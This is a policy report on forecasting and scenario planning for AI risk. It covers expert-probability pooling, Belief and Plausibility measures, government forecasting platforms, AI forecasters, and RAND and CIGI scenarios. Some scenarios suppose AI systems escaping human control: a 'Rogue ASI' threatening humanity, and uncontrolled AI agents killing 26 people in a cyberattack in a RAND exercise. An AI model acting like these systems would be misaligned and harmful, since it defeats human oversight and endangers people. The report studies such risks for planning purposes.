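The two detectives' pooled odds are 7/3. Setting *a* = 2 squares the odds to 49/9, a probability of about 84%. That is correct if both detectives started at 50% and their leads are independent. If they read the same file, the pooled probability should stay at 70%. Researchers choose *a* by checking which value would have worked best on past questions.

### One number for two camps

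In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. The table pools only those two numbers.

| Method | Pooled chance |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (or median) | 12.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with *a* = 2 | 0.03% |
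| Both treated as independent evidence, starting from a 1% chance | 3.2% |

The two standard methods of pooling the forecasts give estimates that differ sevenfold. A government considering a precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5% would adopt it using the arithmetic mean and reject it using the geometric mean of odds.

There are good arguments for both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds. If one camp is right and a government has no idea which, it faces an even chance of a 0.1% risk and a 25% risk, and the arithmetic mean gives the correct overall risk. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both camps have made noisy estimates of the same underlying risk. It also gives the same result whether a government pools the forecasts before or after everyone updates correctly on the same new evidence. But a single overconfident forecast of zero makes the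 pooled odds zero, however high the other forecasts are.

Extremizing creates a bigger problem because raising the odds to a power assumes that 50% is the natural starting point, which is reasonable for a close election but not for human extinction. The last row of the table starts from 1% instead, by multiplying the two forecasters' odds and dividing by the odds of the starting point. This change raises the result from 0.03% to 3.2%. Tetlock and colleagues note that forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened, but extinction caused by AI has no base rate.

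The median has a different weakness, which is that it can depend on exactly whom the organisers invite. Suppose 12 sceptics all say 0.1% and 11 worried people all say 25%. The median is 0.1%, but if one sceptic leaves and two worried people join, it becomes 25%.

Nobody in this example believes a pooled figure such as 12.6% or 1.8%, and a government that saw only one such figure would not know that its advisers had split into two camps.

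### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also combines randomness with ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, recommends two further measures that separate the two. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an apocalypse.) The measures come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which statisticians developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

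Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the three sides you can see, one has a star and two are blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one side is known to have a star, so the Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against an outcome from 1. Two sides are known to be blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance about the hidden sides.

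To give a probability, you have to guess what is on the hidden sides, but Belief and Plausibility don't require that guess. If stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the ones you have seen, the chance of a star is 1/3, or 33%. If each hidden side is as likely to have a star as not, the chance is 5/12, or 42%.

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], for certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to one:

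Belief = *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *N* = *C* + *I*

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calculates probability as *C* / (*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out. Very different opinions can therefore produce the same probability. An expert who says 25% could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] if they think they know the odds precisely, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if they think there is hardly any evidence either way. The Plausibility of a catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

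By the same arithmetic, the two camps in the 2023 debate could have agreed about the evidence for catastrophe. If sceptics held [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and concerned people held [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], their probabilities would be 0.1% and 25%, but both would have a Belief of 0.0005. They would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much anyone knows. Lohn doesn't think this happened, because the participants' written arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. But nobody asked them about this, and their probabilities alone can't show whether he is right.

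### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The result depends on what they think about the remaining 85% and 80%. If both are certain that the rest of the time there will be no catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying each part of one triplet by each part of the other gives:

- both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
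- both expect no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to one, so Belief and Plausibility both become 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

If the experts have no evidence against catastrophe and assign the remaining weight to uncertainty, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. These don't conflict, so both rules give a combined Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. Belief has risen roughly tenfold only because the experts meant something different by "15%" and "20%".

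Yager's rule shows the disagreement between the two camps. If the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% leave no room for ignorance, it gives a Belief of about 0.03% and a Plausibility of about 25%. Dempster's rule gives 0.03% for both, which is lower than either camp's estimate and does not show that they disagree. This matches the extremized figure in the table above because Dempster's rule and the extremized calculation are identical when there is no ignorance.

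Dempster's rule can give much worse results when experts disagree strongly, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one analyst is 99% certain that a cyberattack caused a blackout and gives a storm 1%. Another is 99% certain that equipment failure caused it and also gives a storm 1%. The storm is the only explanation that neither has ruled out, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain, although both analysts thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule is far more sensible here. It gives the storm a Belief of 0.01% and assigns the remaining 99.99% to ignorance.

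But Yager's rule fails in other cases. If ten experts all give a catastrophe 15% and claim no ignorance, combining them all at once assigns about 80% of the total to ignorance, even though they agree completely. Both rules assume that each expert brings independent evidence, but AI experts mostly read the same papers and use the same models. For experts with shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which multiplies their assessments together using weights. Ten experts who say 15% then produce 15%. However, when no expert claims any ignorance, logarithmic pooling is the same as the geometric mean of odds, so it again combines the two camps into a single 1.8% that hides their disagreement.

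Lohn advises continuing to ask experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers can help with decisions. For example, if Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%, an official can usually support a precaution that is worthwhile at a 1% risk and reject one that makes sense only above 40%. For measures in between, research that reduces the ignorance may be more useful than another survey. This is only a rough guide, because Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility don't always set limits on the true probability when experts conflict.

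The answers are still personal judgements. Forecasters have years of practice with probabilities but very little with Belief, and Lohn accepts that they may be less accurate when they use it. He defends the method mainly as a better way to think and communicate about risk.

### How well can people see 25 years ahead?

Tetlock and colleagues ran a rare test of forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 forecasters judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question and also judged which national borders would change. The last of the 25-year questions resolved in 2022.

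The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Across all three periods, nuclear proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters.

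Expertise didn't help with forecasts about borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and other forecasters 0.092. Errors on these forecasts grew about two and a half times faster as the deadline moved further away. Tetlock and colleagues had expected expertise to help most where specialists understand lasting causes and get feedback on their judgements.

Pooling helped in both cases, and it helped most over 25 years. The researchers compared the simple average with a more elaborate formula designed to use the different information in different forecasts. The elaborate formula did better over 5 and 10 years, but the simple average did slightly better over 25. This is probably because forecasters had useful private knowledge about the near future, while their disagreements about the distant future were mostly noise.

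This is evidence that some long-range forecasting works, but the researchers deliberately chose favourable questions. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, for fairly well-known reasons. The groups were tiny, and the researchers attribute much of the success to easy questions in a calm period of history. AI is changing quickly, and specialists have no earlier case of superintelligence to learn from.

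Forecasters also handled long deadlines inconsistently. If an event has the same chance *f* in each period, its chance over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 20% risk every five years therefore means a 36% risk over ten years and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this formula implies. Governments should expect the same mistake when they ask AI experts for forecasts to both 2030 and 2100.

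Luck can affect a forecaster's reputation. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and other forecasters gave 13%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if any had been. Nobody can tell from that one decade which group had judged the danger correctly.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.998, and one who gave it 1% gets nearly the same score, 0.980. Their logarithmic penalties, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability they gave, differ more, at 6.9 and 4.6. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives forecasters a stronger incentive not to dismiss the danger, but the penalty comes only after the catastrophe, when it is too late to be useful.

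Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so they lack the feedback that makes pooling work. Reciprocal scoring, which the Forecasting Research Institute used in its 2022 tournament, avoids the wait by rewarding people for predicting one another's answers. But forecasters who all make the same mistake still score well.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A conditional forecast, such as LEAP's estimates for slow and rapid AI progress, gives the chance of an outcome if something else happens. It is most useful to a government when the condition is a policy. If forecasters put the risk of a major AI accident at 11% without a licensing law and 6.5% with it, an official can weigh the 4.5-percentage-point reduction against the law's cost.

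Pooled forecasts can help a government judge a law only if forecasters estimate what the law would cause. An ordinary conditional forecast also reflects the circumstances in which a government would pass it. For example, if there is an even chance that serious warning signs will appear, and a government is much more likely to pass the law if they do, a forecast that assumes the law has passed will give more weight to futures with those signs.

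| | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs appear | 80% | 20% | 12% |
| No warning signs | 20% | 2% | 1% |

The law reduces the risk in both rows. But 80% of the worlds with the law are dangerous, compared with 20% of the worlds without it. The risk is therefore (0.8 × 12%) + (0.2 × 1%) = 9.8% if the law passes and (0.2 × 20%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 5.6% if it doesn't. An official who compared those two accurate forecasts would think the law nearly doubled the danger. One remedy is to ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law passes, which changes the forecasts to 6.5% with the law and 11% without it.

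Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If the government passes the law, nobody can check the forecast for the world without it. Prediction markets must refund every bet whose condition isn't met, which is one reason they have been slow to offer conditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A US government programme called FOCUS studied the problem between 2017 and 2021 by testing ways of forecasting what would have happened if events had gone differently.

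### What governments have tried

The US government has tried crowd forecasting repeatedly for more than 20 years, and most of its projects have ended or stalled. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) traces this history. It was written for Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre that had campaigned for a new government platform. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up a market for bets on geopolitical events, but closed it the same year after a public outcry about betting on national security.

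The intelligence agencies' research funder, IARPA, had more success. In 2010 it opened a classified prediction market for staff with top-secret clearance. The same year it started a tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, in which rival research teams looked for the best ways to collect and combine forecasts. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won the tournament and beat the classified market by 25% to 30%, even though the market's users could read secret intelligence. This was not a direct comparison with the written reports that intelligence analysts normally give to ministers and presidents.

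The tournament ended in 2015 without changing how most officials got their information. Ciocca and colleagues give three reasons why such programmes stalled. Some advanced the science without a particular user in mind. A more accurate probability is harder to show off than a stealth aircraft. The programmes also fell into what Pentagon staff call the "valley of death", where researchers have finished their work but the people who buy equipment consider the result too immature to adopt.

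Later platforms tried to connect forecasting more closely to policy. CSET ran a public crowd forecasting project called Foretell. Axios reported on it alongside CSET's scenarios for technological tension between the United States and China. Foretell then became INFER, which the University of Maryland and a private company launched in February 2022 with questions about AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. They also planned two platforms for government staff.

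Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's internal forecasting platform, is the example Ciocca and colleagues most admire. It started in 2020, and by April 2021 about 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had used it. By November 2021, users had made 19,000 forecasts. Participants are anonymous, and their only reward is a place in the accuracy rankings. These figures show that officials were willing to make forecasts, but not how accurate the forecasts were or whether any minister changed a decision because of one.

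Ciocca and colleagues also interviewed 25 policy experts and former analysts about what would make forecasts useful. Most wanted percentages instead of words such as "likely", which American intelligence standards define as anything from 55% to 80%. The interviewees' own figures for "moderately likely" mostly ranged from 50% to 75%. They wanted to know who had made a forecast and why, and they wanted analysts who disagreed with the crowd to explain their reasons. Many wanted forecasts to appear in the briefings officials already read.

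One interviewee asked for percentages rounded to the nearest five, to avoid false precision. Such rounding is sensible for forecasts of a war or an election, but it would turn both 0.1% and 1.8% into zero, so a briefing on AI catastrophe would leave out most of the disagreement.

On average, the interviewees put the chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years at 74%. That window closes between 2027 and 2032, so researchers will soon be able to score the forecast.

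### Can AI do the forecasting?

AI has become much better at forecasting in 2026, and the best systems are now about as accurate as the best people on short-term questions. Early in the year, superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year. By July the institute had concluded that several systems had probably caught up already, as it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

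That timing surprised most forecasters. In a LEAP survey published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the test's human benchmark in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. AI matched the benchmark well before those dates, though the forecasts were about beating it.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the argument, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human score dates from one exercise in 2024, while the newest AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute had to adjust statistically for difficulty. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions are about sport, weather and finance, where fast access to data matters more than judgement. Developers also enter many systems, so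 one could reach the top by luck. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says the test leaves out the gains people make by working in teams.

Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 people, groups and AI systems on ForecastBench had reliably beaten that price by August. The superforecasters' median and a system from Cassi AI came closest. A system could do almost as well as the best humans on these questions just by copying the market price.

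The objections are reasonable, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. But AI has also done well in live competition. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems forecast the same set of about 50 questions, humans took the top two places and an AI came third. In the summer, AI systems finished first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an AI win that summer at only 15%. Luck matters a lot over 50 questions, so the result fits rough equality better than a decisive AI lead.

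Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting has therefore held so far. It covers teams of people with simple software as well as individuals, which makes it harder to refute with one tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July, suggests that it should be clear within two years whether they are right. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace and far outperforms people, their claim that people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict will be wrong.

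Even if AI forecasts are only as accurate as human ones, they are far cheaper. A typical AI forecaster directs a general language model through a long research process and may start several assistants to work on different parts of the question. Astral Codex Ten's author paid $8 to ask one whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes, it cited 212 sources and put the probability at 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. At that price, a ministry could track hundreds of short-term questions every week. Mantic, which makes such systems, has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

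Agreement between AI systems is weak evidence that their forecasts for 2040 are right. The systems learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so averaging their forecasts removes less error than averaging forecasts from independent people would. Developers can test a system's long-range forecasting on past events by giving it only old data, but the underlying model may have read about the outcomes in training.

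Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on the conditional questions that matter most for policy than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected the systems to get better at conditional questions gradually, but thought they were still behind top superforecasters.

Better forecasts may not change many decisions unless officials know how to use them. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing accurate ones. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten ran into this problem when he asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, which he supports. They gave chances of 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was too unusual for them to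 forecast well and kept supporting the treaty. He may have been right to do so even if the forecasts were accurate, because campaigning could be worthwhile if it raised that small chance enough. To find out, he would have needed forecasts of the treaty's chances with and without the campaign.

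## Can scenario planning work when forecasts disagree?

A government that can't get a reliable probability for superintelligence can still work out how its plans would fare with superintelligence and without it. Scenario planning is a group of methods for doing this. Planners describe several different futures, decide what they would do in each, and look for plans that hold up in more than one. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends it as a complement to forecasting, because neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions about AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

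### Three questions and eight worlds

Planners usually build scenarios from a few important questions that nobody can answer yet. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), published in Foreign Affairs in January, gives a clear example. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government.

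They ask whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or plans to imitate it later. If progress levels off, they expect AI to be "bounded and jagged", meaning it reaches limits and is much better at some things than others. Each question has two answers, so there are eight possible worlds.

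| World | Superintelligence? | Copying | Is China racing? | What the United States would concentrate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Getting there first and guarding the result |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Using its lead responsibly and keeping safety work in step |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Resilience against threats that spread quickly |
| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Using a brief lead to build defences |
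| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Steady research and rapid adoption |
| Six | No | Hard | No | Safety and shared prosperity |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Spreading American systems abroad quickly |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Making American and allied systems the world's default |

In World One, the first country to build superintelligence might keep a lasting economic and military advantage. Sullivan and Feldman say the United States might then have to consider a second Manhattan Project, publicly funded and as secret as a weapons programme. It would have to choose between one central organisation, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which might get results faster. It would tighten chip controls as far as it could enforce them and protect data centres against theft and sabotage. It would also have good reason to negotiate with China, since neither country wants to lose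 control of a superintelligence. But an agreement to hold back would be fragile, because each side could gain by breaking it.

China is racing in World Seven too, but AI is bounded and jagged, and rivals soon copy each advance. No country can stay ahead for long, so countries compete to get the rest of the world to use their systems. Private investors probably spend too little, because competitors can copy whatever they pay for. For this world, Sullivan and Feldman propose that the United States help finance data centres and networks abroad, and perhaps publish or widely license safe versions of its main systems. Secrecy achieves little here, and in extreme cases chip controls could set back America's effort to spread its technology.

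Worlds One and Seven differ on whether superintelligence is coming and on how easily rivals can copy. Changing one answer at a time shows which question matters more for chip controls. The controls are still valuable in World Five, which is World One without superintelligence. They are much less useful in World Three, which is World One with easy copying, and almost useless if China has developed its own alternative to American chips. The case for chip controls therefore depends more on how easily rivals can copy than on whether superintelligence is coming, so advisers who argue only about AI timelines may miss the question that divides them on chips.

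Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they think most likely as a base case and check that each policy makes sense there. Officials would then look at the worlds in which the United States is most exposed, even unlikely ones, and ask which policies would still work, which they could reverse and which would do damage. The government would keep a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, and intelligence agencies would update the odds as evidence came in.

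Those odds are hard to set because the answers affect one another. Suppose an official sees a 30% chance that superintelligence is achievable, a 60% chance that copying is hard and a 50% chance that China races. If these answers were unrelated, World One and World Two would each have a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5). But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence first. If the chance of a race is 80% whenever superintelligence is achievable, World One rises to 14.4% and World Two falls to 3.6%. American policy also changes the odds, since chip controls make copying harder.

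### RAND's and Canada's scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, wrote eight scenarios for RAND about the world after AGI, which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. They reviewed published work, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. The scenarios vary by how many actors develop AGI and who gains power as a result.

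| | The US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers in a close race | Coalition of democracies leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

The columns are outcomes, so readers have to work backwards to what would produce them. In the first scenario, for example, the United States and its allies come out ahead although several countries have AGI. That requires the United States to keep its lead in research and talent, its allies to help deny chips to rivals, and developers to keep AGI under control. Technical leadership also has to bring a geopolitical advantage. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would, because a country that follows quickly might get the same benefits.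 This approach draws on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list the assumptions that could ruin a plan if they proved wrong and choose signs that would show them failing.

All eight scenarios assume that AGI is possible and would transform the world. Pavel and colleagues deliberately looked for extreme outcomes and did not try to cover every future. Even in the two scenarios where AGI development stops, it stops because people halt it, not because the technology turns out to be ordinary. The scenarios can help a government think about what might go wrong after AGI, but not estimate how much a plan would waste if the normal technology view is right.

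*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, covers a wider range of possible futures. They wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, after a March 2025 workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The scenarios look ahead to 2030 and vary by how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers lead the field.

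- In AI Stall, AI hardly improves but becomes easier to control. The main danger is misuse.
- In Precarious Precipice, AI is advanced but short of AGI, and people slowly hand over decisions to it.
- In Hypercompetition, two or more actors control superintelligences and may fight an extremely fast war.
- In Hyperpower, one actor controls the only superintelligence and could become a global tyrant.
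- In Rogue ASI, nobody controls the superintelligence, and it threatens humanity's existence.

Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence within a few years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the scenarios to illustrate neglected risks, so this share does not mean they give superintelligence a 60% chance. They expect enormous change even if AI stalls, because businesses would still adopt the AI that already exists, much as businesses once adopted electricity. They recommend international cooperation in all three superintelligence scenarios, and this suits Canada because it is unlikely to win an AI race.

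### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

A written scenario doesn't show how officials would react to it. Since 2025 RAND has been testing their reactions in short role-playing exercises called "Day After AGI". RAND had earlier used the same format to study nuclear proliferation and then, in *Strategic Information Warfare*, a cyber conflict during a war between Iran and the United States.

Each of RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the president's most senior security officials, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players receive a briefing about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss it and recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they have to respond again. Girven, of RAND, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours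 by policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND now reports hundreds of runs on its page for the games.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the first published results, which cover six runs. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for support.

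Players all saw the same fictional intelligence, but they could not tell whether either technical claim was true. They also disagreed, as experts do outside the exercise, about what China would gain by getting to AGI first, how long the advantage would last and how much time was left to act. These judgements largely determined their advice. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage wanted the government to respond aggressively and bypass its normal procedures to act quickly. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

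Players asked for a way to check claims about AI quickly and to judge whether a lead would last. They also wanted an agreed framework for working with AI companies to be in place before a crisis. Many favoured investment and looser energy rules to help American developers, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or classified data.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about the players in another RAND crisis exercise, which was run four times. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later it turns out that AI agents nobody controls were responsible. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former top officials, ten were current or former government staff and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run,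 11 of the 12 players were analysts. The results are therefore better evidence of how policy experts think than of what a real cabinet would do.

These players faced a choice between incompatible responses before they knew who had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

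Players tend to ask for whatever would have helped in the crisis they have just played. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), 119 participants across ten runs faced a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. Their top priority was better biological surveillance. Requests that recur across different crises are more informative. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced criminals exploiting an AI model that the government had publicly backed. These officials also wanted their own technical experts, because they had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

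In a later version, players took the parts of business and civil society leaders (Society Speaks, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario*, 2026). *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on observations from five exercises, interviews and published research to conclude that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time. Large customers, investors and insurers could demand safety measures from AI developers, while employers and unions could plan for lost jobs. A small company that uses AI could start by naming an executive responsible for it, listing where it uses AI and making sure a person can override important decisions. Most of these steps are worth taking even if AGI is never developed.

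### Choosing a plan by its regret

Scenarios show in which futures a plan works, but not which plan to choose. One way to choose without knowing how likely each future is is to compare regrets. A plan's regret in a given future is how far its payoff falls short of the best plan's payoff in that future. Suppose a government can choose a crash programme to build AGI, broad adoption of AI across the economy and armed forces, or a hedge that does some of each. The payoffs here are made up, and higher is better.

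| Plan | Payoff if superintelligence is near | Payoff if it is not | Regret if near | Regret if not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 80 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Broad adoption | 10 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Hedge | 60 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Weaker hedge | 35 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The hedge is not the best plan in any of the futures, but it is never more than 20 points behind the best one. Each of the first two plans can fall 70 points behind. An official who follows the minimax regret rule, which selects the plan with the smallest worst-case gap from the best plan, would choose the hedge.

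Someone who does have a probability, *p*, that superintelligence is near can check that choice against the expected payoffs:

crash programme = 80*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 60*p*

broad adoption = 10*p* + 90(1 − *p*) = 90 − 80*p*

hedge = 60*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 70 − 10*p*

The hedge has a higher expected payoff than broad adoption when *p* is above 2/7 (about 29%), and a higher one than the crash programme when *p* is below 5/7 (about 71%). It is therefore the best of the three for anyone whose estimate lies between those figures. For an official who puts the chance at 20%, broad adoption has an expected payoff of 74 and the hedge 68. Accepting the hedge would lose that official only six points, while a colleague who puts the chance at 50% would gain 15, so they have room to compromise.

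The weaker hedge shows how minimax regret can mislead. Without the stronger hedge on the list, the weaker one would rank first, with a largest regret of 45 against 70 for both the crash programme and broad adoption. Yet it beats the crash programme only when *p* is below about 36% and broad adoption only when *p* is above about 64%, so its expected payoff, 45 − 10*p*, is never the highest. A government that tossed a coin between the crash programme and broad adoption would have an expected payoff of 45 if superintelligence is near and 55 if it is not, ten points more than the weaker hedge in each case.

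With these numbers, a hedge is worth considering only if its two payoffs add up to more than 100. Many real compromises might fail that test. A half-funded crash programme could build data centres too small to reach AGI while still employing the engineers whom hospitals and armies need to adopt AI. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy is a different sort of hedge, meant to preserve as many long-term options as possible.

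Minimax regret also depends on which plans are on the list. Adding a reckless programme worth 150 if superintelligence is near and −100 if it is not raises the best possible payoff in the first future to 150. The hedge's largest regret then rises to 90, while the crash programme's stays at 70. The rule now selects the crash programme, although nobody would choose the reckless one and the original payoffs are the same. Officials who use regret should check that a far-fetched option isn't deciding the result.

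### Testing a plan against many futures

Real plans depend on much more than one yes-or-no question. Robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed, uses computer models to test plans against hundreds or thousands of futures. It is meant for deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them.

Analysts begin with a proposed plan, a list of uncertain factors and a minimum acceptable result. They give each factor a range and run the plan through many combinations. Four factors with ten values each produce 10,000 combinations. The analysts then look for what the failures have in common. A plan for AI might fail mostly when rivals copy new models within six months and a war cuts off chips from Taiwan. Officials could add a domestic source of chips and run the test again. They consider probabilities only at the end, when they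 ask whether those conditions are likely enough to justify the cost of protecting against them.

A government can use a minimum standard to spot a bad compromise that it would miss by comparing regrets. If it needs a payoff of at least 50, the good hedge meets that standard in both futures, the crash programme and broad adoption each meet it in one, and the weaker hedge meets it in neither.

Water managers have used the method on the Colorado River to find out which combinations of drought and growing demand would cause water shortages. They have long records of the river's flow and understand the physics. AI planners have neither. Running a bad model 10,000 times only repeats its errors, and a plan that succeeds in 9,000 of those futures doesn't have a 90% chance of success, because the analysts chose the ranges of conditions to test.

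For AI, governments will probably have to settle for a simpler version, in which people judge a measure against a handful of written scenarios, roughly as a RAND paper on resilience does. In favourable futures, resilience to AI risk mainly protects profit margins and competitive positions. It becomes more important as the risks grow more severe and spread more easily between organisations. In some intermediate scenarios, a country that lost the initial race to advanced AI could later overtake the winner by managing the risks better.

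### Three objections

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as written, but often easier to believe. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations for any reason. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, but the two estimates can't both be right, because the first question already covered a break after an invasion.

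A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. Readers of AI 2027 are more likely to remember its story than the footnote about the team's later median date. Exercises could have a stronger effect, since players spend two hours acting as if the crisis were real.

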